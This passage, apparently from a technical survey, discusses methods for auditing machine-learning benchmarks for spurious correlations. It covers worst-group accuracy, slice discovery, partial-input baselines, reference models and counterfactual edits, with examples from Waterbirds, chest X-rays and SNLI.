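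Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, divide the change differently. Their *covariate shift* measures how much the distribution of images differs, and their *concept shift* measures how often the rule for labeling an image differs. Under the simplest choice of loss these are

$$M_{\text{cov}}=\frac12\int\big|P(x)-Q(x)\big|\,dx,\qquad M_{\text{cpt}}=\Pr\big[f_{\text{train}}(x)\neq f_{\text{test}}(x)\big],$$

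where $f_{\text{train}}$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ are the labeling rules. The probability comes out differently on training and test images, so there is a minimum and a maximum version. Zhang, He and colleagues prove that a model's expected loss on the test data is at most its loss on the training data plus the covariate shift plus the minimum concept shift. They argue that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes it challenging, and a small concept shift, which makes it solvable.

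An audit for spurious correlations may need the opposite. When each Colored MNIST image is reduced to its shape and color, the split with 85% color-label agreement in the pool and 10% in the test data has a covariate shift of 0.375. The most accurate rule follows color in the pool and inverted color in the test data, so the two rules disagree on every image and the concept shift is 1, the worst possible value. Yet this is the one standard split that is well-specified, and it is solvable in principle because shape predicts the label equally well in the pool and the test data.

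In Waterbirds, a gull is a waterbird on any background, so the true labeling rule never changes and the true concept shift is zero. But Zhang, He and colleagues estimate the labeling rules by training one model on each side of the split, and a model trained on the skewed images would rely on the background and mislabel many gulls in forests. This reliance, which the benchmark was built to expose, could raise the estimated concept shift well above zero.

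In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) measured how much the two kinds of change affect real networks. Using 9,600 photographs of faces, balanced by gender and by four hair colors, they trained six networks to predict gender. When the networks trained on faces with blond and black hair and were tested on faces with brown and gray hair, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. When the mix of hair colors stayed the same but each color was paired with the other gender in testing, it fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so those networks must have been relying on hair color.

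New cue values can cause large drops in accuracy. In the same experiments on a four-color version of Colored MNIST, unseen colors alone cut average accuracy from 93.9% to 37.9%. The size of a drop therefore doesn't show which kind of change caused it, so identifying the cause requires the group table.

### Accuracy in each group

Once the groups are known, the auditor trains a model by ERM and measures its accuracy on each group, because a high average can hide poor accuracy in one of them. Sagawa and colleagues report that a standard 50-layer network trained to convergence on Waterbirds correctly classified 97.3% of test images on average but 60.0% in its worst group.

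The 97.3% is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues used this weighting, rather than the plain share of test images classified correctly, because the test groups are balanced and the training groups are not. This is reasonable for an ID figure, but it means the rare groups have little effect on the average. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images and 11.1% of the test images, so a 40-point drop in accuracy on them lowers the weighted average by about half a point and the plain average by 4.4 points. A model that looked only at the background would have a weighted average of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Papers that report "average accuracy" on Waterbirds may mean either average, so comparing their results requires checking which one each paper used.

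"The ERM result" on Waterbirds also covers a wide range. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy in the same paper was 21.3%, and after a single pass through the data it was 6.7%, while the weighted average stayed above 93%. Yang and colleagues, who tuned sixteen settings and picked the best by worst-class accuracy, got 69.1%. The dataset is the same in all four cases. An auditor who wants to know whether a split can expose reliance should therefore record how the model was trained, and preferably try several ways. (The spread of ERM's accuracy over groups also serves as a criterion for whether a benchmark can separate methods at all.)

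Group accuracy has to be measured on held-out images, because a large network can memorize 56 unusual birds. The network that scored 60.0% in its worst test group had scored 100% in every training group.

For X-rays, the usual measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. In a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist marked which collapsed lungs in the test data had been treated with a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Anyone who saw only the overall AUC would have overestimated how well the network finds untreated cases.

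Those AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If all types of collapsed lung are compared with the same images, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each type, weighted by how common the types are. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, which gives $0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.77=0.906$ rather than 0.87. Perhaps the relabeling left out some films that the overall figure includes. The discrepancy doesn't matter much here because the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is so large, but the check takes a minute and can reveal that a group table doesn't cover the whole test set.

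Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group the model gets right, but not how often a given answer is wrong. For example, a model can catch more of the collapsed lungs that have no drain by raising many more false alarms. Among the models Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

### How far the minimum falls by chance

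For a group of $n$ test images and a true accuracy $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 70% accuracy, the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set give a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3.5 points. If the test data had been as skewed as the training data, that group would have had about 68 images, and the interval would have been plus or minus 11 points. The group's 133 validation images give an interval of about plus or minus 8 points, which is a lot of noise when choosing between settings.

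These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Yang and colleagues retrained ERM with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.7 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The test images were identical each time, so the variation came from training. This variation is more than twice the standard error from sampling, so one trained network is not enough to characterize the split.

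Worst-group accuracy is biased downward because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups of 50 images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the four is on average about one standard error below the truth. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about 74%, even though no group is weak. At least one group would score 70% or lower in about 22% of such audits. With 642 images per group, the expected minimum is 78.4%, which is still 1.6 points too low.

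An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the worst group on one set of images, such as the benchmark's validation data, and measuring its accuracy on another. If there are too few images for that, the auditor can simulate the group accuracies many times, assuming that all groups have the same true accuracy, and check how often the lowest simulated accuracy is at least as low as the lowest observed one.

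### Other reasons for a weak group

A model may have low accuracy on a group for reasons other than chance or reliance on the spurious feature. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally has different accuracies in different groups, because the groups contain different mixes of cases. They study groups of people, but the argument applies here too.

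The group table is a quick way to check whether a model relies on the background. If the model does, its accuracy should be lower for both kinds of bird when the background conflicts with the bird. Most rival explanations would produce a different pattern, as these invented accuracies illustrate.

| Cause | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Matching minus conflicting |
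|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the background | 98% | 88% | 70% | 94% | 17 points |
| Forests hide the birds | 88% | 96% | 86% | 94% | 0 |
| Few waterbirds in training | 98% | 98% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The last column is the average accuracy of the two matching groups minus that of the two conflicting ones. In the second row, land backgrounds are harder. In the third, the model leans toward the more common label. In both, waterbirds on land have the lowest accuracy or tie for it, so an auditor who looked only at the lowest accuracy would get all three cases wrong in the same way. Real effects don't add up this neatly, especially near 100%, so a difference of a point or two means little.

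This test needs drain annotations on films both with and without a collapsed lung. The drain study had them only for films with one, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that nobody had annotated drains on the archive's other films. If the network relies on drains, it should raise false alarms on those other films when a drain is present. Without that check, the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 could also arise because untreated collapsed lungs are smaller and harder to spot.

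An auditor can compare groups after matching them on some measure of difficulty, such as a radiologist's rating. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) proposes an automatic measure. They train ten networks, average the networks' predicted probabilities for an image, compute the entropy of that average, and then average the entropy over the course of training. A high score means that the predictions are spread across several classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean score was 0.36 on the ordinary test images and between 0.54 and 0.64 on three newer collections. Most of the drop in accuracy on the newer collections came from images with high scores.

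Mistakes on images with low scores are more suspicious, because the networks agree on a wrong answer. Şimşek and colleagues attribute these mistakes to wrong labels or to a cue that belongs to another class, such as sea behind a plane, which makes the plane look like a ship. However, the score is not an independent measure of difficulty, because all ten networks learned from the same training data and a strong cue can make a hard image look easy.

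**Label errors.** If a model is right on 95% of the cases in a group but 10% of the labels there are wrong, its measured accuracy is $0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=86\%$, assuming there are two possible labels and the model's errors are unrelated to the label errors. To check for this, an expert can relabel a random sample from each group, including images where the model's prediction matched the label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reviewed bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal" and found that only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease had been labeled "abnormal". The model's AUC for that group was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Signs of the disease are also subtle in those images, so both label errors and subtlety may contribute to the lower AUC.

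Another option is to replicate the finding on data with better labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) first used a chest X-ray archive with labels taken from the text of radiology reports, then replicated its main result on a collection where a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

Waterbirds on land conflict with the background cue and are also the rarest group, so the table above can't show which of the two lowers the model's accuracy on them. Rarity does matter by itself. Sagawa and colleagues tried *group DRO*, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and accuracy in the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. To test the effect of the correlation, an auditor can retrain on 56 images from each group, which keeps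 the number of waterbirds on land the same but stops the background from predicting the bird. If accuracy on that group rises even though the training set has shrunk by 95%, the correlation was lowering it. If accuracy doesn't rise, the result is ambiguous, because the model has also lost most of the images it could use to learn what birds look like.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the two causes need different treatments. They kept a network's learned features fixed and rebalanced only the data used to train its final classification layer. This clearly raised worst-group accuracy on datasets where spurious correlations dominated, but had no effect on datasets where some cue values were merely rare.

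**A different mix of cases.** When the groups are hospitals, or men and women, each contains several labels, and the shares can differ. Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's accuracy with that of the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble the group. For a performance measure $m$, a group $a$ and a variable $V$ to control for, they compute

$$T_a=\mathbb{E}[m\mid A=a]-\mathbb{E}_w[m],\qquad w\propto P(A=a\mid V).$$

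If $T_a$ is zero, differences in $V$ account for the gap. The earlier model that ignores drains scored 86.8% at a hospital where 40% of the films show a collapsed lung. Reweighting the films from all hospitals to the same 40% also gives 86.8%, so $T_a$ is zero and label frequency accounts for the whole gap.

The right variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. Controlling for the label works when the groups' images look alike within each label and the model isn't told which group an image is from. Controlling for the input works when an input's chance of having each label is the same in every group. Pfohl and colleagues show that if neither approach works, only the optimal predictor's risk score accounts for the differences, but an auditor doesn't normally have an optimal predictor.

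When a spurious feature such as a drain is visible in the image, the auditor also can't control for the whole image, because no image in the no-drain group matches one in the drain group. The auditor has to control for something coarser, such as the label together with a severity rating. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that a $T_a$ of zero doesn't show that a model is good, since a very poor model can have a $T_a$ of zero as easily as an optimal one.

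Sampling can achieve the same control as weighting. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* drew the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group before comparing the groups. *Slicing Through Bias* did something similar for a known gap between men and women in detecting collapsed lungs, because drains were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap was significant with the natural mix of drains ($p<0.001$) but not after balancing them ($p>0.1$). The paper concludes that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap. That is plausible, but losing significance is weaker evidence than a measured reduction, particularly if balancing also discarded data. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap before and after balancing.

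### When nobody has labeled the groups

All of this requires a record of the spurious feature, which often doesn't exist. A radiologist found the drains only by looking through the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say this kind of error review takes less work than labeling every subtype in advance, but depends on what the reviewer happens to notice. The reviewer can easily miss a rare subtype.

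*Slice discovery* methods automate the search. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the goal as finding a subset of the data that is coherent enough for a person to interpret and on which the model's expected loss exceeds the overall loss by some margin. The search needs held-out data because a large network makes almost no errors on its training data.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a very simple version. For each label, they used *k*-means clustering to group test images that had similar internal features in the network. They then picked one cluster with many errors and one with few. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% of the low-error one, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster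 and 26% of the other, even though the model's AUC was much higher on images with hardware than overall.

Later tests on planted cues are encouraging, with reservations. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) added two artificial marks to medical images and treated only one as known. Comparing accuracy across groups defined by the known mark revealed a gap but missed a much larger one caused by the other mark. Without access to either mark, automatic discovery found groups whose accuracy reflected the hidden gap. It also returned a group that matched neither mark. Because the images were real, that group might reflect a third cause of errors, or it might have no meaning.

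Benchmarks for these methods can overstate their accuracy. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its own method with four others using Precision@10. For each true error slice, this measure takes the ten most typical images from each discovered slice, counts how many belong to the true slice, and keeps the highest count. It doesn't penalize discovered slices that match no true slice, so returning more slices can raise the score. If a true slice makes up 10% of the data, two slices of randomly chosen images would score about 15% and twenty would score about 30%. The comparison allowed most methods between 2 and 20 slices. In an audit, the true slices are unknown, so the auditor has to inspect all twenty discovered slices without knowing which one is the best match.

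*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a more basic objection to clustering a network's internal features, as most methods do. Training encourages a network to discard nuisance variation, so failures caused by, say, the settings of the X-ray machine may leave no trace in those features. This matters less for an audit of reliance, because a model can't depend on a cue that its features don't carry. Even real clusters may not be usable. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that discovered groups in medical imaging can be clinically opaque, and a group that no one can describe can't be used to name the spurious feature in the benchmark's claim.

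Searching for weak slices also makes the bias of the minimum much worse. If a model is right 80% of the time everywhere, the weakest of 100 candidate slices of 50 images each would score about 65% by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the output of a slice search as a list of candidates. One of its searches on language-model errors returned a slice defined by three conditions at once, with an error rate of 95%. The paper cautions that such a combination is not separate evidence that each condition explains the errors. An auditor should search one half of the held-out data, write down the best candidate in words, and label that feature by hand in the other half. The feature can then go into a group table like any other. Salaudeen and colleagues' OODSelect instead uses the results of many models to select test images.

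## Testing the split with reference models and edited inputs

A group table can show that a cue's association with the label reverses between the training and test data. This reversal affects scores only if networks trained on the pool learn the cue and using it changes their answers on the test images. Suppose every film from one hospital carries a tiny serial number that predicts the diagnosis. The association would appear in the table, but if each film is shrunk to 224 pixels a side for the network, the number becomes illegible and the split doesn't test reliance on it.

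Trained networks can also use a cue that an ideal predictor would ignore. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) represented handwritten digits so that a linear classifier could separate low digits from high ones perfectly. They then added one number to each image to represent a background color. The more often this color agreed with the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test data where the color always disagreed with the label. An ideal predictor would use the digit and be right on every image, so the split is misspecified under a strict reading of the definition. Yet it exposes reliance on color in a trained model. An audit should therefore report the behavior of both trained networks and the ideal predictor.

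### Three models to compare

The auditor trains three models on the same pool. One gets only the spurious feature and another gets only the core features; these two are the *reference models*. The third gets the whole input and stands in for the best predictor $f_P$.

In the hospital example, the reference models are the drain detector and the lung model. With two possible labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let $b$ be the share of test images on which only the core model is right, and $d$ the share on which only the cue model is right. Then

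$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{cue}}=b-d,$$

and any model that goes along with the two whenever they agree has an accuracy between $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}}-b$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}}+d$. At hospital C, $b$ is 48.4% and $d$ is 5.4%, so the range runs from 39.6% to 93.4%. The rule that used both signs got 79.8%. At hospital B, $b$ is only 6.6% and $d$ is 11.1%. Using the drain there can cost at most 6.6 points and can gain 11.1.

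If the two reference accuracies are close, a model can replace the core feature with the cue without losing accuracy, and the split can't distinguish models that rely on the cue from models that don't. But a wide gap isn't enough to show that a split is well-specified. When the 90% environment of Colored MNIST is the test set, color agrees with the label in 45% of the training pool. A color-only model therefore learns to predict the opposite of the label that the color indicates, and it gets 10% on the test set, while a shape-only model gets 75%. This 65-point gap is as wide as the one on the only well-specified split, yet this split is misspecified because a model trained on the full input follows shape. An auditor would miss this without training the full-input model.

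### Building the reference models

Colored digits are the easiest case because converting them to grayscale should leave only the shape, but the usual conversion formula preserves some color information as brightness. It gives green about twice the weight of red (0.587 against 0.299), so red digits come out darker than green ones. Each digit in the standard dataset has ink in only one of the two color channels, so taking the larger of the two values at each pixel gives the same image for both colors. To check the conversion, the auditor can assign colors at random, convert the images and train a network to guess the color. If the conversion removed the color, the network should be right half the time. For the color-only model, the auditor can replace each image with a uniform patch of the digit's color. Averaging the color over the whole image would leak some information about shape, because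 a 1 has less ink than an 8.

For photographs, there are two common ways to build the core-only model. One is to cut out the object and put it on a neutral background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses plain black, plain white and noise whose strength falls as spatial frequency rises, as in natural scenes. The other is to paste objects onto random backgrounds in training, so that the background no longer predicts the label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which aims to train better models, prefers swapping because a model trained on cut-outs also needs reliable segmentation at test time.

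*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) reports enough results to run this comparison on real photographs. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, each with 5,045 training and 450 test images. Xiao and colleagues used an automatic segmentation program to separate the objects from their backgrounds, then recombined them. The results can serve as an audit of one training pool, the unedited photographs, with four candidate test sets. All three models are 50-layer networks of the same type. The background-only model was trained on images in which strips of background covered the object. The network trained on images with random backgrounds serves as the core-only model.

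| Test images | Background-only | Random-background | Ordinary | Ordinary minus random-background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.1% | 73.2% | 86.0% | +12.7 |
| Pasted on a background from the same class | 45.8% | 71.3% | 73.8% | +2.5 |
| Pasted on a background from a random class | 17.1% | 71.5% | 53.6% | −18.0 |
| Pasted on a background from the next class on the list | 11.5% | 71.1% | 48.8% | −22.3 |

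Guessing would score 11%. Relying on the background helps on the first two test sets and hurts on the last two. The ordinary network scores 18 points lower when the background is useless, and only about four points lower still when it is consistently misleading.

The random-background network had trained on pasted images and the ordinary one had not, but this does not explain the 18-point difference between them. A network trained on pasted images with backgrounds of the right class got 51.4% on random backgrounds, slightly less than the ordinary network.

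The choice of core-only model matters more for the unedited photographs. A network trained and tested on objects against black scored 84.2%, 1.8 points below the ordinary network's 86.0%. The estimated benefit of the background therefore ranges from 2 to 13 points, depending on the reference model. The network with black backgrounds has an advantage because the segmentation program has already outlined the object. It scored just 54.6% on unedited photographs, so it has to be tested on cut-out objects.

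Cue-only inputs can also leak information about the core feature. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on cut-out objects got about 23% on images meant to contain only background, probably because the size of the covered rectangle roughly indicates the size of the object. Blacking out the object along its outline leaks more than covering it with a black rectangle. A network trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs scored 55.8% with the outline blacked out and 34.0% with the rectangle.

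For the X-rays, a drain classifier can serve as the cue-only model once the auditor converts its output into a diagnosis. Kina and Petersen trained one on a small annotated subset of the CheXpert archive. It reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, with an uncertainty of about ±0.10. An auditor should check such a classifier on films where drains and collapsed lungs don't occur together, because it may have learned to recognize the collapsed lung, in which case the cue-only model would be using the core feature.

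### Reading half the input

In text, the usual cue-only model is a *partial-input baseline*, a model trained and tested on only part of each example. The best-known ones come from natural language inference (NLI), where each example has two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The task is to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). Since the label describes a relation between the sentences, the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it.

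Two groups trained models on the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a classifier that counts words and word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a neural network and covered ten datasets, some of which appear here.

| Dataset | Source | Always choosing the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
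|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Gururangan and colleagues | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| SPR | Poliak and colleagues | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SICK | Poliak and colleagues | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| ADD-1 | Poliak and colleagues | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The right comparison is with the commonest label. On ADD-1, 85.3% sounds impressive, but the model had learned nothing.

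The high scores on SNLI come from how workers wrote its sentences. Each worker got a photo caption and wrote one new sentence, the hypothesis, for each label. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "nobody", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. In the instructions, the example of entailment changed two dogs in a field to animals outdoors, and "outdoors" became one of the strongest signs of entailment.

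A model can be accurate on partial input without relying on a spurious cue. SPR includes templated hypotheses, such as one about whether a judge was aware of a dismissal. A person could guess the answers to many of these from knowledge of judges, and Poliak and colleagues allow that this may be legitimate. An auditor has to look at what the partial-input model learned before calling the cue spurious.

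Workers wrote SNLI's training and test sentences in the same way, so the cue works about as well on the test set as in training. The standard test set therefore resembles hospital B. To make a test set closer to hospital C, Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of three full-input models they retrained scored 72.7% on these *hard* examples, against 93.4% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts.

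Part of the 21-point gap probably comes from ordinary difficulty, since examples with disputed labels or odd sentences also end up among those a classifier gets wrong. Keeping only the examples it gets wrong also creates a new cue. As Gururangan and colleagues noticed, if the contradictions containing "no" are removed, "no" then indicates one of the other two labels. A model that ruled out the classifier's answer on each hard example and picked at random between the two remaining labels would score 50%. Tuning a model on the hard examples could therefore raise its score without improving its inference.

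### What a partial-input score can't show

A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't prove that the data is free of spurious correlations. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to SNLI. Each premise gets A, C or E, and each hypothesis gets B, D or F.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
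|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with each label, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it. A full-input model could therefore score 100% without using the rest of either sentence, while baselines that used only one code word would score at chance.

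Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this kind in the real dataset. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which they described as solving 15% of the examples that had been too hard. In one of these, the noun was "camera", the hypothesis was about a boy crying, and the model correctly answered contradiction. They regard the extra noun as useless to a person, but that may be too strong, because people usually smile for cameras and the word therefore hints at the answer. The result still shows that a baseline can miss usable patterns that involve just one word outside its input.

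The 15% is also a net figure. It is the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% of examples that the smaller model got wrong, so the larger model may have solved more than 15% of those examples while failing on some that the smaller model got right. For this reason, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies similar tests to language models that look for the error in a software agent's failed run, reports losses as well as gains.

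A baseline can also fail because it is weak. On four of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, the network always chose the most common label. On one of these, SICK, which has only about 10,000 examples, a better network might have done better. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only model on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, which is a sensible choice when the models under test are also pretrained.

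**A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain information about the label, but a full-input model may not depend on it.** *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this on SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. One author rewrote each premise so that the unchanged hypothesis deserved a different label, and the other checked the result by labeling the new pair without seeing the intended label. A model that answered from the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

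They then tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model trained on ordinary SNLI, on 50 edited examples for each change of label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, compared with 16% for the word-counting model, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise. The title claims more than this. RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary test examples was 91%, and the edited ones came from a subset that should have been easier than average. Srikanth and Rudinger say accuracy was consistently above 70%, but one figure was 42%. With 50 examples, the standard error of that figure is 7 points, so the low accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the model still labeled the neutral hypotheses as neutral because of their wording,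 even after the premise had made them true. The results fit a model that uses both sentences and gives the hypothesis too much weight.

### Changing one feature at a time

NLI has no true core-only model because the core feature is the relation between the sentences, which a network can't determine without the hypothesis. The auditor can instead edit the inputs, changing one feature of an example while holding the other fixed, and compare the model's answers. The answer should change when the edit changes the core feature and with it the label, but not when the edit changes only the cue.

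By themselves, these comparisons measure a model's reliance on a cue, but the auditor can also test the split by applying them to the benchmark's own test data. Removing all the drains from hospital C's films would raise the accuracy of the rule that used both signs from 79.8% to 88%, so the cue was lowering the score. At hospital B, the same edit would lower accuracy from 91.2% to 88%. A model may treat a cue's absence as evidence, so assigning the cue at random is safer than deleting it.

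**Background swaps.** Xiao and colleagues tested whether models rely on backgrounds by pasting objects onto new ones. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which can lower accuracy even if the model doesn't use backgrounds. To control for this, they compared accuracy on pasted random backgrounds with accuracy on pasted backgrounds of the right class, and called the difference the *BG-gap*.

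| Network | Unedited | Same-class background | Random background | Cost of pasting | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| MobileNet, trained on all of ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 21.3 | 13.6 |

Without the control, the two ResNet-50s would seem to depend on backgrounds almost equally, with total drops of 20.7 and 19.9 points. The control reduces the second figure to 6.0. The two networks have the same design, so the difference in the BG-gap comes from how they were trained. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference. An auditor should therefore measure reliance in networks trained on the benchmark's own pool, not borrow a figure from elsewhere.

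Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background from another class made the network predict the background's class. Because that figure counts an object if any of the many backgrounds tried fooled the network, it is a poor guide to how often this happens on an ordinary test set. A model that can classify backgrounds also doesn't necessarily depend on them. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on backgrounds alone, but their BG-gap tended to be smaller.

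**Contrast sets.** For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples from ten datasets that changed the correct label. For example, they rewrote a few phrases to turn a negative film review into a positive one. The editors were researchers who knew the task well, and they did not check each edit against a model, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. The paper reports accuracy and *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

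The models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples across all ten datasets. Members of the team also took the test for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model's drop | People's drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 78.8 |
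| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 6.8 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (reading comprehension) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 17.6 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the edited examples aren't simply harder. This is convincing for the film reviews, but on Quoref people's scores fell almost half as much as the model's. That figure is noisy because people answered only about a hundred questions.

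Consistency helps reveal how often a model gives the same answer to reviews with opposite labels, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Each IMDb set has two such reviews, so a model that gives both the same answer is right on one and wrong on the other. If the accuracy on the original test reviews also holds for the 488 that the team edited, the figures imply that the model gave both reviews the same answer in about 22% of pairs, and that these pairs account for nearly all the failures.

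That still doesn't identify the cue. The model might have relied on the film's genre or the director's name, or it might have missed an unfamiliar phrase. A good score isn't conclusive either, because experts can't write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* makes a more specific edit by moving a single cue within the record of an agent's run and leaving the actual error where it was. Any change in the model's answer therefore comes from moving the cue. The paper also measures accuracy, because a model can depend on a cue even if its answer doesn't follow the cue to its new position.

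### Edits made by generative models

Expert edits took one to three minutes each for most of Gardner and colleagues' datasets and about 15 minutes for sentence parsing. Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could make these edits, because an edit that correctly changes the label usually requires a model that can already do the task. Language models have weakened this objection. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a language model to change the premise as little as possible so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a chosen label. This automates Srikanth and Rudinger's edit, though someone still has to check the labels.

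*UNMASK* (2026) makes the opposite kind of edit, removing a cue from a sentence pair while preserving the contradiction. One such cue is a contrast between extreme words, such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, which raises the odds of a contradiction label about tenfold. In a published example, the edit removed this cue and three related ones at once. If a model's answer changed after such an edit, the auditor would know that the model relied on at least one of the four cues, but not which.

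Image-editing models can also reveal cues that nobody had listed. *DocVCE* (2025) generates altered versions of scanned documents to explain a classifier's decisions. In some cases, adding or deleting an identification number alone changed the predicted document type. *RoentMod* (2025) combines two existing image generators into a chest X-ray editor, checks the editor with radiologists, and uses it to look for shortcuts in diagnostic models.

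The main danger is that the editing model has learned the same correlation as the model under test. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned methods for filling in backgrounds because such a model might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. *RadEdit* (2023) shows that when an earlier editing method, LANCE, removed a collapsed lung from an X-ray, it also removed the chest drain. A classifier that relied only on drains would change its prediction on the edited X-ray, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that it had relied on the lung. RadEdit prevents this by using hand-drawn outlines of the collapsed lung and the drain, so that the software can edit one without changing the other.

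Newer editors are more reliable. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who didn't know which method had produced an image judged 224 of the new method's 240 edits valid (93.3%), compared with 197 of RadEdit's 240 (82.1%). That still leaves one faulty edit in 15, so if a classifier changes its prediction on 5% of edited films, faulty edits could account for all of those changes.

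An auditor can use published methods to catch or limit unintended changes to edited images. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the region that should change and accepts an edit only if enough changes inside it and little changes outside. This would catch an edit that removed a drain outside the region. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) instead adds a penalty during editing for changing features that are spuriously related to the label.

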